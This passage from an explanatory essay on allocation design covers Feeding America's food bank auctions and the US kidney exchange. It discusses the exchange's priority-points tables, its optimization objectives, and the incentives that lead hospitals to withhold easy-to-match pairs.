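He used other simulations to separate the sources of the gain. Letting staff offer each load to every food bank, instead of about ten, accounts for 16% of it. Another 36% comes from signalling, because a food bank can show how much it wants a load by how much it bids. The largest part, 48%, comes from batching, or allocating the day's loads together. If loads come up one at a time, a food bank may fill its shelves with pasta in the morning and have no room for the cereal it needed more in the afternoon. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of 4 to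 66 tons for signalling and 16 to 83 for batching, so batching may not matter more than signalling.

Offering food only to the nearest food bank achieves just 20% of the auctions' value, because the load goes back to the donor if that food bank refuses it. If staff instead offer the load to the next nearest food banks in turn, the value rises above the old queue's and the food travels about half as far. The loss therefore comes from stopping after one offer, not from preferring short journeys. Altmann notes that the Trussell Trust in Britain and SecondBite in Australia link food banks with nearby donors. He treats this as equivalent to making a single offer, but accepts that other networks may face different problems.

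Random assignment delivers every ton of food but leaves food banks worse off than if they had received nothing, because they have to store food they cannot use. The size of that loss depends on Altmann's assumption that storage costs rise with the square of the stock. Still, an optimizer that maximized tons delivered would choose this rule over every other rule in the table.

### What a winning bid measures

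Both economists measure welfare by the value food banks place on food, as revealed by their bids. Managers place these bids, which reflect freezer space, volunteers' time and the cost of a truck as well as clients' hunger. These practical concerns matter because food can spoil when a warehouse is full. But a load can also score well on this measure merely because it is easy to store.

Bids depend on budgets too. When the US government shutdown in autumn 2025 affected programs that usually provide baby formula, Daryle Bascom of the Food Bank for Central & Northeast Missouri tried to buy a truckload of it. A food bank in New York won the load for 40,000 shares, more than Bascom had in his account, according to Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution*. The winning bid shows that New York was willing and able to give up more of other foods,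 but not whose infants had less to eat.

In Altmann's estimates, a share is worth up to four times as much to one food bank as to another, so he needs a common unit before he can add their benefits. He gets one by assuming that the part of each load's value that his model can't explain varies by the same amount at every food bank. A different assumption could change the total benefit, but it should not change the number of food banks that gained, because he compares each food bank only with itself to get that number.

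Food banks also disagree about their purpose. Some concentrate on what Feeding America calls "foods to encourage", which have the highest nutritional value, while many others try to relieve hunger with whatever variety of food they can get. Prendergast notes that clients often value carbonated drinks that have little nutritional value, so a food bank that buys them may be meeting its clients' wishes while harming their health. His later finding that nutrition suffered little concerns the food that small food banks acquired, and Altmann's data end when a food bank wins a load, so neither result measures whether clients went hungry less often.

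Prendergast replies that Feeding America had no better information. Susannah Morgan, who ran the Food Bank of Alaska and served on the task force, told Sutton about a truckload of pickles in five-gallon buckets that she was once offered through the queue. She could spend $5,000 shipping them or lose her place in line. Unlike the staff making the offer, she knew what was in her warehouse, what shipping cost and what people in Alaska wanted.

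A better formula would have helped only a little. Staff could have given food banks with high goal factors fewer but better loads, but Prendergast found that the goal factor accounted for only about a third of the lasting differences in the quality of food that food banks bought. This is a good reason to let food banks' bids decide where each load goes, but a weaker reason to treat the value of those bids as a measure of hunger relieved. Feeding America could keep the auctions and check separately how much hunger they relieve, for example by surveying clients.

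### Misjudgements and revisions

The task force had planned for one share to buy about one pound of average food. Prendergast reports average prices of 0.13 shares per pound in the first seven months and 0.17 over the next nine years. The designers had not foreseen how many loads would sell at zero or negative prices, and they had expected food banks to spend their shares faster. The mistake did little harm because bidders could look up past prices, and a food bank's buying power depends on its fraction of all the shares, not on the price level.

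Some of the safeguards for small food banks proved unnecessary. Feeding America wanted to move unpopular food quickly, so it dropped the one-day delay on negative bids once it no longer worried that small food banks would miss them. The share of loads with negative prices rose from 5% in 2010 and 2011 to 25% in 2014, perhaps partly because negative bids were allowed sooner.

As of 2017, the Fairness and Equity Committee had never met, because no food bank had appealed to it for extra shares. Prendergast takes this as a sign that food banks were satisfied with the auctions. Altmann found a few food banks whose spending did not match the goal factors he calculated for them. The largest mismatch was in a known food desert, an area where healthy food is hard to buy, and he suggests that food banks like this one probably do ask the committee for more shares.

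Produce needed a bigger change. A load took at least a day to sell and then had to travel to a food bank and on to a pantry, spoiling along the way. In 2015 Feeding America decided to move produce, which had made up around 30% of the food at auction, to a separate platform and give each load to whichever food bank could collect it fastest. Altmann, whose data span the change, describes produce going to one or two urban food banks that had already been taking almost all of it. Allocating produce by speed instead of through budgets based on need reduces spoilage but favours food banks that have a truck free nearby.

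### The system in 2025 and 2026

Food banks were still bidding twice a day in late 2025, and those in poorer areas still received more shares. But Sutton reports that Feeding America was considering a change to posted prices. Food banks would buy loads directly, as in a supermarket, which would be faster and simpler. The argument for the change is that two decades of data suggest prices are now predictable.

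The baby formula is a counterexample. At a price based on past sales, it would probably have gone to whoever clicked first, and the task force chose sealed bids to prevent that kind of race. Sutton expects the same kind of rush whenever demand jumps, as it did that November when the government froze SNAP, the federal food assistance program. Altmann did not simulate posted prices, but his results suggest that selling each load as it arrives would lose some of the gain from batching. A shop that opened at fixed hours with the day's loads on display might therefore do better than one that never closed.

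The produce platform is less well documented since 2015. Feeding America's *2025 Fall Impact Report* (2025) describes a strategy for 2030 that aims to give people more "fresh, healthy, preferred food". Auction prices are a poor guide to that goal. Produce was among the lowest-priced foods because food banks already had so much of it, and those low prices are little evidence of whether clients were eating enough.

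The data on need are also changing. The US Department of Agriculture has discontinued its annual report on household food security (Flood, 2026). Feeding America has used that report to estimate hunger in every county and is looking for other sources for 2027 onwards, according to its *Food insecurity reaches every U.S. community*. If the goal factor still uses the population and poverty counts that Prendergast described, the auction budgets can continue as before, but Feeding America would lose a separate measure of hunger to check them against.

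## What a kidney exchange tells its optimizer to count

Food banks show how much they want a load by bidding for it. Patients do not bid for kidneys, so the people who run a kidney exchange have to decide what each possible transplant is worth and write those values into the objective.

Most people are born with two kidneys and can live normally with one, so a patient with kidney failure may have a relative or friend who is willing to donate. Often, though, the patient's body would reject that person's kidney. The patient and donor can then enter an exchange as a *pair*. If two pairs enter and each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient, the pairs swap donors and both patients get a transplant.

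One of the US exchanges belongs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national organ allocation policy. McMahon (2023), in *Align OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Blood Type Matching Policy*, traces it to a working group that formed in 2004. The exchange opened in 2010, and by mid-2015 its optimizer was running twice a week on about 260 patients and 280 donors.

### Cycles, chains and compatibility

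Two pairs that swap donors form a *cycle* of length two. In a cycle of three, the first donor gives to the second patient, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In an OPTN cycle, hospitals must schedule each donor operation to start within 24 hours of the previous one's start, because a donor might otherwise back out once their own partner had a kidney. This makes long cycles hard to arrange, so OPTN limits them to three pairs.

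A *chain* begins with a *non-directed donor*, someone who offers a kidney without a particular patient in mind. That donor gives to the patient in one pair, whose donor gives to the patient in the next, and so on. The last donor gives to someone on the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys, or waits to continue the chain in a later match run. Because each patient can get a kidney before their own donor donates, the operations can be weeks apart, and OPTN sets no limit on a chain's length. In *Penalties and Rewards for Fair Learning in Paired Kidney Exchange Programs*, Carvalho, Caulfield and colleagues (2023) simulated Canada's exchange and found that cycles of three were very important, while longer cycles and chains of more than five patients added little.

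Blood type rules out many donors. People with type O can give to anyone but, with a few exceptions, can receive only from type O donors. Type A donors can give to A and AB patients, type B donors to B and AB, and type AB donors only to AB. A patient with a type O donor often needs no exchange, because the donor can give to them directly. The pool therefore fills with type O patients whose donors have other types. In OPTN's match runs from January 2013 to February 2015, 64% of the patients were type O but only 30% of the donors were.

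Antibodies also rule out some donors. A patient who has been pregnant or has had a blood transfusion or an earlier transplant may have antibodies against *antigens*, proteins on other people's cells. The patient's *calculated panel reactive antibody* (CPRA) is the percentage of donors whose tissue their immune system would reject. A patient with a CPRA of 80% can accept one donor in five, and one with a CPRA of 98% can accept one in fifty. A CPRA of 100% is rounded, so patients with that figure occasionally find a match. OPTN (2024) bases CPRA on the antigens that a hospital lists as unacceptable for its patient. A hospital could raise a patient's CPRA by listing more antigens, but it would also turn away every donor who has any of those antigens, which limits the scope for gaming.

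### The clearing problem

In each match run, software works out which donors are compatible with which patients and finds the possible cycles and chains. The same pair often appears in several of them, and each donor can give only once, so the optimizer has to pick exchanges that do not overlap. Number the possible exchanges from 1 to m. Let wⱼ be the total points for the transplants in exchange j, and let xⱼ be 1 if the optimizer picks that exchange and 0 if it does not. The *clearing problem* is to maximize

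w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

subject to one constraint for each pair and each non-directed donor: the x's of all the exchanges that include them must add up to no more than 1.

This is an *integer program* because every x has to be a whole number, since nobody can carry out half a swap. Carvalho and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, but that current software works well in practice. The optimizer that OPTN uses came from Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

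Choosing the weights, w, is harder. If every transplant scores 1, the optimizer maximizes the number of transplants. OPTN instead gives every match 100 *priority points* and adds more for certain features of the patient, donor or match, so its objective is a weighted total.

### From a flat bonus to a sliding scale

OPTN's first points table dated from 2006. Woodbury and Stewart proposed a replacement in *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* (2015). OPTN's board approved it that December, but it needed new programming and did not take effect until 24 October 2019. The final values appear in OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019).

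| Reason for points | 2006 table | From October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Any match | 100 | 100 |
| Each day the patient has been registered | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| CPRA 20–79% | 0 | 5 to 75 |
| CPRA 80–84% | 125 | 125 |
| CPRA 85–94% | 125 | 200 to 300 |
| CPRA 95–97% | 125 | 500 to 900 |
| CPRA 98% | 125 | 1,250 |
| CPRA 99% | 125 | 1,500 |
| CPRA 100% | 125 | 2,000 |
| Patient's blood type O / B / A / AB | 0 | 100 / 50 / 25 / 0 |
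| Paired donor's blood type AB / A / B / O | 0 | 500 / 250 / 100 / 0 |
| Close tissue match | 200 | 10 |
| Patient under 18 at registration | 100 | 100 |
| Patient once donated an organ | 150 | 150 |
| Patient's donor gave but the patient got nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Under the 2006 table, a patient who could accept one donor in five got the same bonus as a patient who could accept one in a hundred, and a close tissue match earned more points than that bonus. The tissue match was a proxy for how long the kidney would last. By 2015 there was evidence that a close match made little difference when donor and patient were unrelated, so OPTN reduced it to a tiebreaker. OPTN also dropped the points for pairing a donor and patient in the same region, but kept the 75 points for pairing them within one hospital, which had previously been split across three headings.

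The new CPRA scale can change which patients get a kidney. Suppose a match run finds two possible exchanges, but only one can go ahead because they share a pair. One is a two-way swap between a patient with a CPRA of 100% and an unsensitized patient, meaning one without such antibodies. The other is a chain of four transplants to unsensitized patients. Leaving aside blood type, waiting time and the other extras, the chain scores 4 × 100 = 400 under either scale. The swap scored 100 + 100 + 125 = 325 under the old scale, so the optimizer chose the chain. Under the new scale the swap scores 2,200, which a chain would need 23 unsensitized patients to beat, so the optimizer chooses the swap and two patients get transplants instead of four.

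The argument for the swap is that the four unsensitized patients will probably get other chances, while the sensitized patient may wait years for another compatible donor. The clearing problem doesn't represent those later chances, so the 2,000 points have to stand in for them.

The ratio of two entries in the table shows how OPTN weighs one claim against another. A patient earns about 26 points for each year of waiting, so the bonus for a CPRA of 100% equals 78 years of waiting. OPTN left the bonus for being a child at 100 points, which was almost as much as the old CPRA bonus but is only a twentieth of the largest new one.

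The blood-type points correct a weakness in CPRA as a measure of who is hard to match. A patient with no antibodies may still wait indefinitely if their donor is type AB, because only AB patients, who were about 1% of the pool, can use that donor's kidney. Type A donors earn more points than type B donors because the pool had a surplus of them. Nearly half of the donors were type A, compared with 18% of the patients.

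Under an October 2019 correction, patients with several donors get the blood-type points of whichever donor earns the fewest. OPTN reasoned that these patients are easier to match. The rule also stops a patient with a type O donor from collecting 500 points by signing up a type AB friend as well.

The million points go to patients whose own donor has given a kidney but whose promised transplant fell through. An ordinary match can earn little more than 3,000 points, so in a run with 260 patients, all the ordinary matches together could not outweigh one match for such a patient. In effect, OPTN used a very large weight to create a lexicographic order that puts these patients ahead of everyone else. The Kidney Committee worried that these patients might "cherry-pick", since they can refuse an offer and keep their priority. It accepted that risk because the first compatible kidney might come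 from a donor of the wrong age or size. According to *KPD system priority points updated*, a notice from UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the system, no exchange had yet failed this way when the change took effect.

### Replaying 136 match runs

To choose the values, UNOS researchers took 136 match runs from January 2013 to February 2015 and solved each one again under 24 different sets of points. They set the weights by comparing these results, not by surveying the public about whose need should count for more, as researchers have done since. Woodbury and Stewart report what happened when only the CPRA scale changed:

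| CPRA | Share of patients | Match rate, old points | Matches, old points | Matches, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 3.0% | 229 | 211 |
| 1–49% | 9% | 6.4% | 178 | 175 |
| 50–79% | 6% | 9.4% | 174 | 182 |
| 80–89% | 5% | 8.0% | 117 | 98 |
| 90–98% | 16% | 2.1% | 105 | 104 |
| 99% | 11% | 0.9% | 31 | 39 |
| 100% | 31% | 0.2% | 22 | 35 |
| All | 100% | 2.6% | 856 | 844 |

Patients with a CPRA of 99% or 100% gained 21 matches, but total matches fell by 12. Patients at 80–89% lost the most, even though the new scale cut nobody's points. Only relative weights matter in a weighted total, and these patients had previously received the same bonus as those at 100%.

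A CPRA scale alone was not enough, as the match rates under the old points also show. Patients with no antibodies matched only a third as often as those with a CPRA of 50–79%. This is probably because an unsensitized patient has little reason to enter an exchange unless their donor has an incompatible blood type, and such a donor is hard to place. In separate replays, points for the patient's blood type raised matches for type O patients from 342 to 367, and points for the paired donor's blood type raised matches for patients with type A donors from 273 to 299. The total number of matches hardly changed in either case.

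The researchers then measured inequality across 86 types of pair, defined by CPRA and the two blood types. They used the standard deviation of the match rates, which is zero if every type matches equally often. It was 7.41 when the optimizer simply maximized matches, 7.02 under the old table, and 6.89 under the set of points closest to the proposal. The improvement is small, and the measure is crude because it would also fall if easily matched pairs lost matches and nobody gained any.

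The Kidney Committee explained that the effect was small because points cannot create a match and only help the optimizer choose when there is more than one solution. If a patient can accept one donor in 1,000, the chance that a pool of 280 donors includes even one with suitable tissue is about 24%, before accounting for blood type. That donor's own patient must then fit into the same cycle or chain. If no such exchange exists, the optimizer has no option that carries the bonus. The researchers tried a scale with more than 10,000 points for a CPRA of 100% and another with only 1,000, and the results were nearly the same as with 2,000. Once a bonus is big enough to decide most of the available choices between solutions, making it bigger does very little.

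The replay is limited evidence. It counted matches, many of which never become transplants, and it solved each run separately, so a patient who matched in one run could still be in the pool for the next. For example, the match rate for children appeared to fall from 1.9% to 0.8%, but much of that drop came from one child who matched four times under the old points and not at all under the new scale. The replay also could not show how the pool would change. If hard-to-match patients leave early, those who remain are easier to match. Unpublished simulations for the committee suggested that this would produce more matches in the long run, making the loss of 12 matches temporary.

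### After October 2019

*An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Booker, Leishman and colleagues, 2021) compared the first four and a half months under the new points with the same months a year earlier. Matches fell from 181 to 141, but the match rate rose from 3.97% to 4.68%, so the match runs must have had fewer patients. Among patients with a CPRA of 98% or more, matches fell from eight to six, while the match rate rose from 0.52% to 0.56%. For patients with type AB donors, who had received the largest blood-type bonus, the match rate rose from 1.05% to 3.65%.

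None of these differences was statistically significant. There were so few matches among the most sensitized patients that only a very large effect could have reached significance. The results are consistent with both the modest gains in the replay and no gain.

The 2019 values still appear to be in force. OPTN's *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy* (2022) dates the last update to its paired-donation rules to 2019 and does not change the points. HRSA's *Policies* (2025), the federal list of later changes, shows no changes to the points table up to November 2025.

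### When priority costs transplants

In the replay, helping sensitized patients reduced the total, but it doesn't have to. *Conflicting objectives in kidney exchange* (Kratz, 2024) shows when the two goals conflict.

If an exchange allows only two-way swaps, giving priority to hard-to-match patients never lowers the total number of transplants. Suppose Ana is highly sensitized and can swap only with Ben. If Ben has no other match, adding their swap raises the total. If the plan already has Ben swapping with Cara, the planner can replace Cara with Ana. Cara loses her place, but there are still two transplants. Alvin Roth and colleagues established this in 2005.

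If the exchange also allows a three-way cycle of Ben, Cara and Dan, no two of whom can swap directly, that cycle gives three transplants, while Ben's swap with Ana gives two. Ben can be in only one of them, so giving Ana priority means one fewer transplant. Kratz proves that an exchange avoids such conflicts exactly when any group of patients who can all receive kidneys together can be enlarged to a group of the greatest possible size. Ana and Ben fail this test because nobody can be added to them. No current program that allows longer cycles or chains passes it. An exchange could add some longer cycles without creating conflicts, such as three-way cycles in which every two pairs could also swap directly. But if the people running a program want all the transplants that cycles and chains can provide, they have to decide whether priority or the number of transplants comes first.

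The United Kingdom decides by ranking its goals. NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the policy of the public body that runs the UK scheme, lists five objectives for its quarterly match runs in lexicographic order, so that each only breaks ties left by those above it:

1. Maximize the number of two-transplant exchanges, including three-transplant exchanges that contain one.
2. Maximize the total number of transplants.
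3. Minimize the number of three-transplant exchanges.
4. Maximize the number of two-transplant exchanges contained in the three-transplant ones.
5. Maximize the total match score.

The first goal limits the damage when a planned transplant falls through. Suppose each planned transplant has a probability p of going ahead and a cycle collapses if any one of them fails. A two-way swap then yields 2p² transplants on average and a three-way cycle 3p³, so the larger cycle yields more only if p is above two-thirds. If a three-way cycle contains a two-way swap, two of the pairs may still go ahead when the third drops out.

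Under the UK's ranking, Ana would get her transplant because her swap counts towards the first goal and the three-way cycle does not. Her antibodies would not affect the choice. If Ben and Cara could also swap directly, the plans would tie on the first goal, and the three-way cycle would win on the second goal, leaving Ana without a transplant.

Sensitization affects only the match score, the UK's fifth criterion, and adds little to it. A patient gets up to 50 points for sensitization and 50 points for each earlier match run they took part in. The most sensitized patient in the UK therefore has an advantage worth one match run, or three months of waiting, compared with 78 years in the United States. Hard-to-match patients collect more waiting points because they stay in the pool longer, but those points only break ties.

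A Dutch pilot that Kratz describes uses the opposite order, first maximizing transplants among certain patients whose antibodies rule out at least 85% of donors and then maximizing the total. In Kratz's model, if a program ranks everyone above such a threshold individually, raising the threshold never reduces the number of transplants. An administrator who thinks priority sacrifices too many transplants can therefore reduce the loss by narrowing the group.

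A ranked list is easier to explain than a table of points, because nobody has to justify the number 2,000. It is also more rigid. The UK's ranking puts one more transplant ahead of any number of points for sensitized patients, and the Dutch pilot's ranking puts one more transplant for a patient in its priority group ahead of any number of other transplants.

### Weights that look ahead

The points table and the ranked list both apply to one match run at a time. An optimizer run on only the current pool may match a type O donor to a patient who had other options, leaving no donor for a type O patient who arrives the following week. In *FutureMatch*, Dickerson and Sandholm (2015) proposed a system that accounts for such losses.

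Experts first choose a long-run goal, such as maximizing the total time that transplanted kidneys last. Software then estimates the quality of each possible match from records of all US living-donor kidney transplants since 1987. It also uses simulations to estimate the *potential* of each kind of pair or donor, meaning how useful it is likely to be in later match runs. The software converts these estimates, and the chance that each match will fail before surgery, into weights that the optimizer uses to solve the usual clearing problem. Dickerson and Sandholm say that humans are poor at working out what each transplant should score today.

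In tests on data from a real exchange, FutureMatch scored higher on the chosen goal than matching that ignored the future. Even when its goal included equity, it did better on efficiency than short-sighted matching that aimed only for efficiency. So some of the efficiency that seems lost to fairness may instead be lost by optimizing one run at a time.

OPTN's subcommittee considered this approach in 2013–2015, with advice from Carnegie Mellon, but postponed it because it required a new optimization algorithm and members wanted more time to weigh its benefits and drawbacks. They also did not yet know how to write a policy that explained to patients, "in a fully transparent way", how such a system would rank them. Meanwhile, the 2006 table was becoming more outdated. A revised table could be ready sooner, and anyone could read it, although UNOS notes that the points are "not visible to users"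 of the matching system.

The subcommittee did adopt one simple way to predict whether a match will fail. Before surgery, a laboratory tests the patient's blood against the donor's cells, and a bad result accounted for over 30% of refused matches. If a patient and donor have already had an acceptable result but their exchange fell through for another reason, the new table gives them 75 extra points in later runs. In April 2015 this would have applied to only 16 possible matches.

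Carvalho and colleagues later tested learned weights in their simulation of the Canadian exchange, where medical experts set the points. They aimed for fair access for patients at different levels of CPRA. Compared with the Canadian rules, their best method raised their egalitarian measure of fairness by 10% and transplants by 6%, and cut waiting times by 24%. It also produced fairer results and more transplants than an optimizer that simply maximized transplants in each run.

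Most of the gain came from a penalty for using a non-directed donor, which neither the Canadian rules nor the short-sighted optimizer included. This penalty mattered more than all the bonuses for patients and pairs combined. Suppose each transplant scores 1 and the penalty is 1.5. The optimizer will then start a chain only if the chain adds at least two transplants to the total possible without that donor. Otherwise it saves the donor for a later run. When Carvalho and colleagues added a suitable penalty to the existing Canadian rules and changed nothing else, the results were about as good as with their learned weights.

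The simulation assumed that people leave the exchange only by taking part in a transplant. In practice, patients die or get kidneys elsewhere, and donors change their minds. Carvalho and colleagues had no good data on departures and saw no reason why they should affect one method more than another. Their view is doubtful for a rule that works by keeping non-directed donors waiting, because the exchange loses the chain it was saving a donor for if that donor withdraws. Before adopting such a penalty, an exchange would need to know how long its donors are willing to wait.

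## Why hospitals kept their easiest pairs out of the exchange

An exchange's optimizer can choose only among the pairs that hospitals enter, and US hospitals do not have to enter any. A hospital with several pairs can arrange swaps among them and send only the remaining pairs to a national exchange. According to Woodbury and Stewart, a conference on paired donation noted in March 2012 that hospitals might be holding back their easy-to-match pairs in this way. Hospitals had a legitimate reason to do this, since a swap within one hospital requires no coordination with others and is more likely to end in surgery.

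### A swap that costs the pool a transplant

Suppose Northside hospital has pairs 1 and 2, who can swap donors with each other. Pair 1 could instead join a three-way cycle with pairs 3 and 4 from Southside hospital. No other exchange is possible.

| What Northside does | Exchange that goes ahead | Northside patients helped | Southside patients helped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters both pairs | 1, 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
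| Swaps them internally | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An optimizer that maximizes transplants picks the cycle, which leaves Northside's second patient without a transplant. If Northside keeps both pairs out of the exchange, one more of its own patients gets a transplant, but two Southside patients lose theirs.

The loss tends to be largest when the hidden pairs are easy to match. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2018) explains why with a simplified model from 2007 that has only blood types O and A. Call a pair easy if the patient is type A and the donor type O, and hard if it is the other way round. Hard pairs far outnumber easy ones, and each needs an easy pair to swap with. In a large pool,

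transplants = 2 × (easy pairs) + 1 × (pairs with matching blood types) + 0 × (hard pairs).

Hard pairs are already queuing for easy partners, so adding another hard pair to the exchange adds no transplants. Adding an easy pair adds two, its own and that of a hard pair that would otherwise have gone without. A hospital that swaps two easy pairs with each other therefore produces two transplants from pairs that could have produced four in the exchange.

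### Why no rule can promise both

Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver showed in 2005 that no rule can always maximize transplants and also make it safe for every hospital to enter all its pairs. Itai Ashlagi and Roth developed the result in 2014. Seven pairs, numbered 1 to 7, are enough to prove it if each can swap only with its neighbours in the sequence. Northside hospital has pairs 2, 3, 4 and 7, and Southside hospital has 1, 5 and 6.

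Each swap uses two pairs, so at most six of the seven patients can get kidneys. If six do, the pair left out must be odd-numbered, because leaving out an even-numbered pair would put an odd number of pairs on each side of it.

If the rule leaves out pair 3 or 7, one of Northside's patients goes without a kidney. Northside can prevent this by swapping 2 with 3 itself and entering only 4 and 7. Pair 1 then has no partner, and the only way to get four transplants from the remaining pairs is to swap 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, so all four Northside patients get kidneys.

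If the rule leaves out pair 1 or 5, Southside can do the same. It swaps 5 with 6 and enters only 1. The optimizer's best plan is then to swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so all three Southside patients get kidneys.

So whichever pair the rule leaves out, one hospital gains by withholding pairs. Choosing by lottery does not help, because at least one hospital would still risk having a patient left out and could remove that risk by withholding. If both hospitals withhold, pairs 1, 4 and 7 have no partners left, and the total falls from six transplants to four.

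Ashlagi and Roth considered a weaker guarantee, under which every patient whom a hospital could have served on its own receives a transplant. With Northside's first two pairs, this guarantee reduces the number of transplants by a third. Ashlagi and Roth proved that the loss is small in almost every large pool, although it can be very large in the worst case. A hospital may also still have a reason to withhold pairs. In the seven-pair example, Northside could serve only two patients alone and gets at least three transplants by entering every pair, but it gets four by withholding. Ashlagi and Roth designed a further rule to address this incentive. Agarwal and colleagues object that the rule suits a single match run, whereas real pairs arrive over time, and that it may be inefficient in practice.

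### What the US records show

To see how much withholding mattered, Agarwal and colleagues combined records of every US kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 with data from the three largest exchange platforms. The biggest was the National Kidney Registry, a private organization, and the others were the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation and the OPTN exchange. Of about 4,400 exchange transplants, 62% took place within a single hospital and involved none of the three platforms.

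The records did not show which pairs each hospital had available, so Agarwal and colleagues could not observe withholding directly and instead looked for wasted type O kidneys. Type O patients depend on these kidneys, so giving one to a patient of another type usually means one fewer transplant in the pool, unless that patient is so highly sensitized that few other donors would do. Hospitals' internal exchanges gave 22.8% of O kidneys to patients of other types, almost none of whom were highly sensitized. The Registry gave 6.5% of its O kidneys to patients of other types, about half of whom were highly sensitized. The pairs that hospitals sent to the Registry also seem to be those left over from internal matching, since 59% of the patients were type O but only 32% of the donors were.

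To estimate the total loss, they simulated the Registry day by day, with new arrivals, proposed matches, refusals, failed blood tests and departures. At its actual size, the simulated Registry produced 0.51 transplants per donor. A platform the size of the median hospital's, with nine donors a year, would produce 0.16. Even Methodist Hospital in San Antonio, which ran the largest internal program, would reach 0.42.

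Raising every hospital to the Registry's rate would add about 500 transplants a year to the 800 then taking place, an increase of 63%. The lower estimate of 30%, or about 240 transplants, counts only the loss at hospitals that did not use the Registry. It drops to 144 if hospitals that used one of the other two platforms were already as efficient as that platform, an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues consider too generous. The estimates also depend on which pairs the hospitals had. With different mixes of pairs, the estimate of 500 ranged from 430 to 640, but every mix came from pairs that hospitals had chosen to submit, so perhaps none resembles the pairs they kept.

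### Poor rewards

Agarwal and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. One is that platforms reward a hospital for entering a pair with the chance that the pair's patient will match, rather than according to how many transplants the pair adds. For an easy pair that chance was about 80%, so a hospital with two such pairs could expect 1.6 transplants from the platform, against two from an internal swap. Even a hospital that cared only about its own patients would therefore have kept both pairs out, although entering them would have given the platform about three extra transplants.

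The table compares a hospital's reward with the number of transplants each kind of submission added at the Registry. The last column covers a points scheme described below.

| What the hospital enters | Chance of a match | Extra transplants enabled | Proposed points when transplanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-directed donor, type O | 0.93 | 1.74 | +1.88 |
| Non-directed donor, other type | 0.84 | 0.86 | +1.02 |
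| Non-O patient (CPRA below 95%), O donor | 0.82 | 1.24 | +0.52 |
| Non-O patient (CPRA below 95%), non-O donor | 0.85 | 0.67 | −0.21 |
| O patient (CPRA below 89%), O donor | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| O patient, non-O donor | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.91 |
| Patient with no donor | 0.22 | −0.03 | −1.13 |

Their main theorem is that hospitals should receive the amount in the third column, the extra transplants a pair enables, instead of the amount in the second. Suppose a hospital that enters a pair gives up c transplants it could have carried out itself. Total transplants rise if the pair enables more than c extra transplants through the exchange, but the hospital gains only if its reward is more than c. These two conditions agree for every value of c only if the reward equals the number of extra transplants.

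The exchange also cannot hand out more transplants than it produces. Let qᵢ be the number of submissions of type i, and let f be the number of transplants that all the submissions yield. Under the theorem, the reward for type i is pᵢ = ∂f/∂qᵢ, the extra transplants from one more submission of that type. If doubling every type of submission doubles the number of transplants, then p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … = f, so total rewards equal the supply. If transplants more than double, total rewards would exceed the supply, and the designer has to reduce them, most for the types whose numbers respond least to rewards. The Registry was large enough that the average reduction came to only about 0.0002 transplants per submission.

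### Hospitals' own costs

The other cause is that hospitals pay most of the cost of using a platform and receive little of the benefit. The Registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for extra tests and staff time. By one estimate, a transplant is worth $1.1 million to society, mostly in longer and healthier life and savings on dialysis. A hospital's revenue from it was $100,000 to $160,000, and its profit was much less. If entering a pair costs $10,000 and the hospital values a transplant at $50,000, the expense is a fifth of the transplant's value to the hospital but less than a hundredth of its value to society.

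Participation rates support this explanation. Small hospitals have the fewest chances to match pairs internally, so if they cared only about their patients, they should have been the most eager to join. But only about 30% of hospitals that performed around 50 transplants a year used the Registry, compared with about 80% of those that performed 250. Costs do not explain everything, because large hospitals of similar size behaved very differently. The University of Wisconsin did over three-quarters of its exchange transplants through the Registry, while the University of California, Davis, did almost none that way.

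Agarwal and colleagues could not measure how strongly hospitals would respond to better rewards. They calculate that even if hospitals responded strongly, with a 1% higher reward bringing in 6% more submissions, correcting the rewards would add at most 120 transplants a year. That is half their lower estimate of the loss, so they recommend that Medicare and private insurers also cover hospitals' costs.

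The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada require hospitals to take part in a single national program. Agarwal and colleagues think a US mandate could work but might backfire if hospitals could respond by giving up exchange altogether. Suppose a platform matches half of all pairs and a hospital values each transplant at $50,000. Entering a pair is then worth $25,000 to the hospital on average. If entering a pair costs more than that, a ban on internal swaps would lead the hospital to stop offering exchanges. Mandates and subsidies may therefore work better together.

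### Points for same-hospital matches

OPTN considered solving the problem by raising the bonus for same-hospital matches in the optimizer's objective. With a large enough bonus, a hospital could enter two pairs that it was able to match itself and be fairly sure that the optimizer would match them with each other.

*Tuning the OPTN's KPD Optimization Algorithm To Incentivize Centers* (Stewart, Leishman and colleagues, 2013) replayed 15 match runs from May 2011 to May 2012 with bonuses from zero to 9,999,999 points. As the bonus rose, total matches fell from 200 to 182, while the proportion within one hospital rose from 4.5% to 19.2%. The share of matches going to patients with a CPRA of 96% or more fell from 14.5% to 11%. Stewart and colleagues still saw a case for the bonus, because hospitals might enter enough extra pairs to make up the loss. The replay could not test this, because no hospital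 had entered the pairs the bonus was meant to attract, those it could have matched itself, during those months.

The later replay of 136 match runs had the same limitation. Woodbury and Stewart report that guaranteeing same-hospital matches reduced the total number of matches from 890 to 852. OPTN had also surveyed transplant professionals and received 543 responses. Of these, 57% said that hospitals had too little incentive to enter pairs they could match internally, but 59.3% said that changing the same-hospital points would not affect whether they entered such pairs. The subcommittee in charge thought it unrealistic to expect hospitals to change their behaviour enough to offset the lost matches. It left the total bonus at 75 points and declined to guarantee same-hospital matches.

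The bonus's deeper weakness is that it rewards a match for its location rather than for what the hospital contributes. If Northside entered pairs 1 and 2 under a guarantee, the optimizer would swap them with each other and leave out both Southside patients, just as if Northside had never entered them.

### Credit for what a hospital contributes

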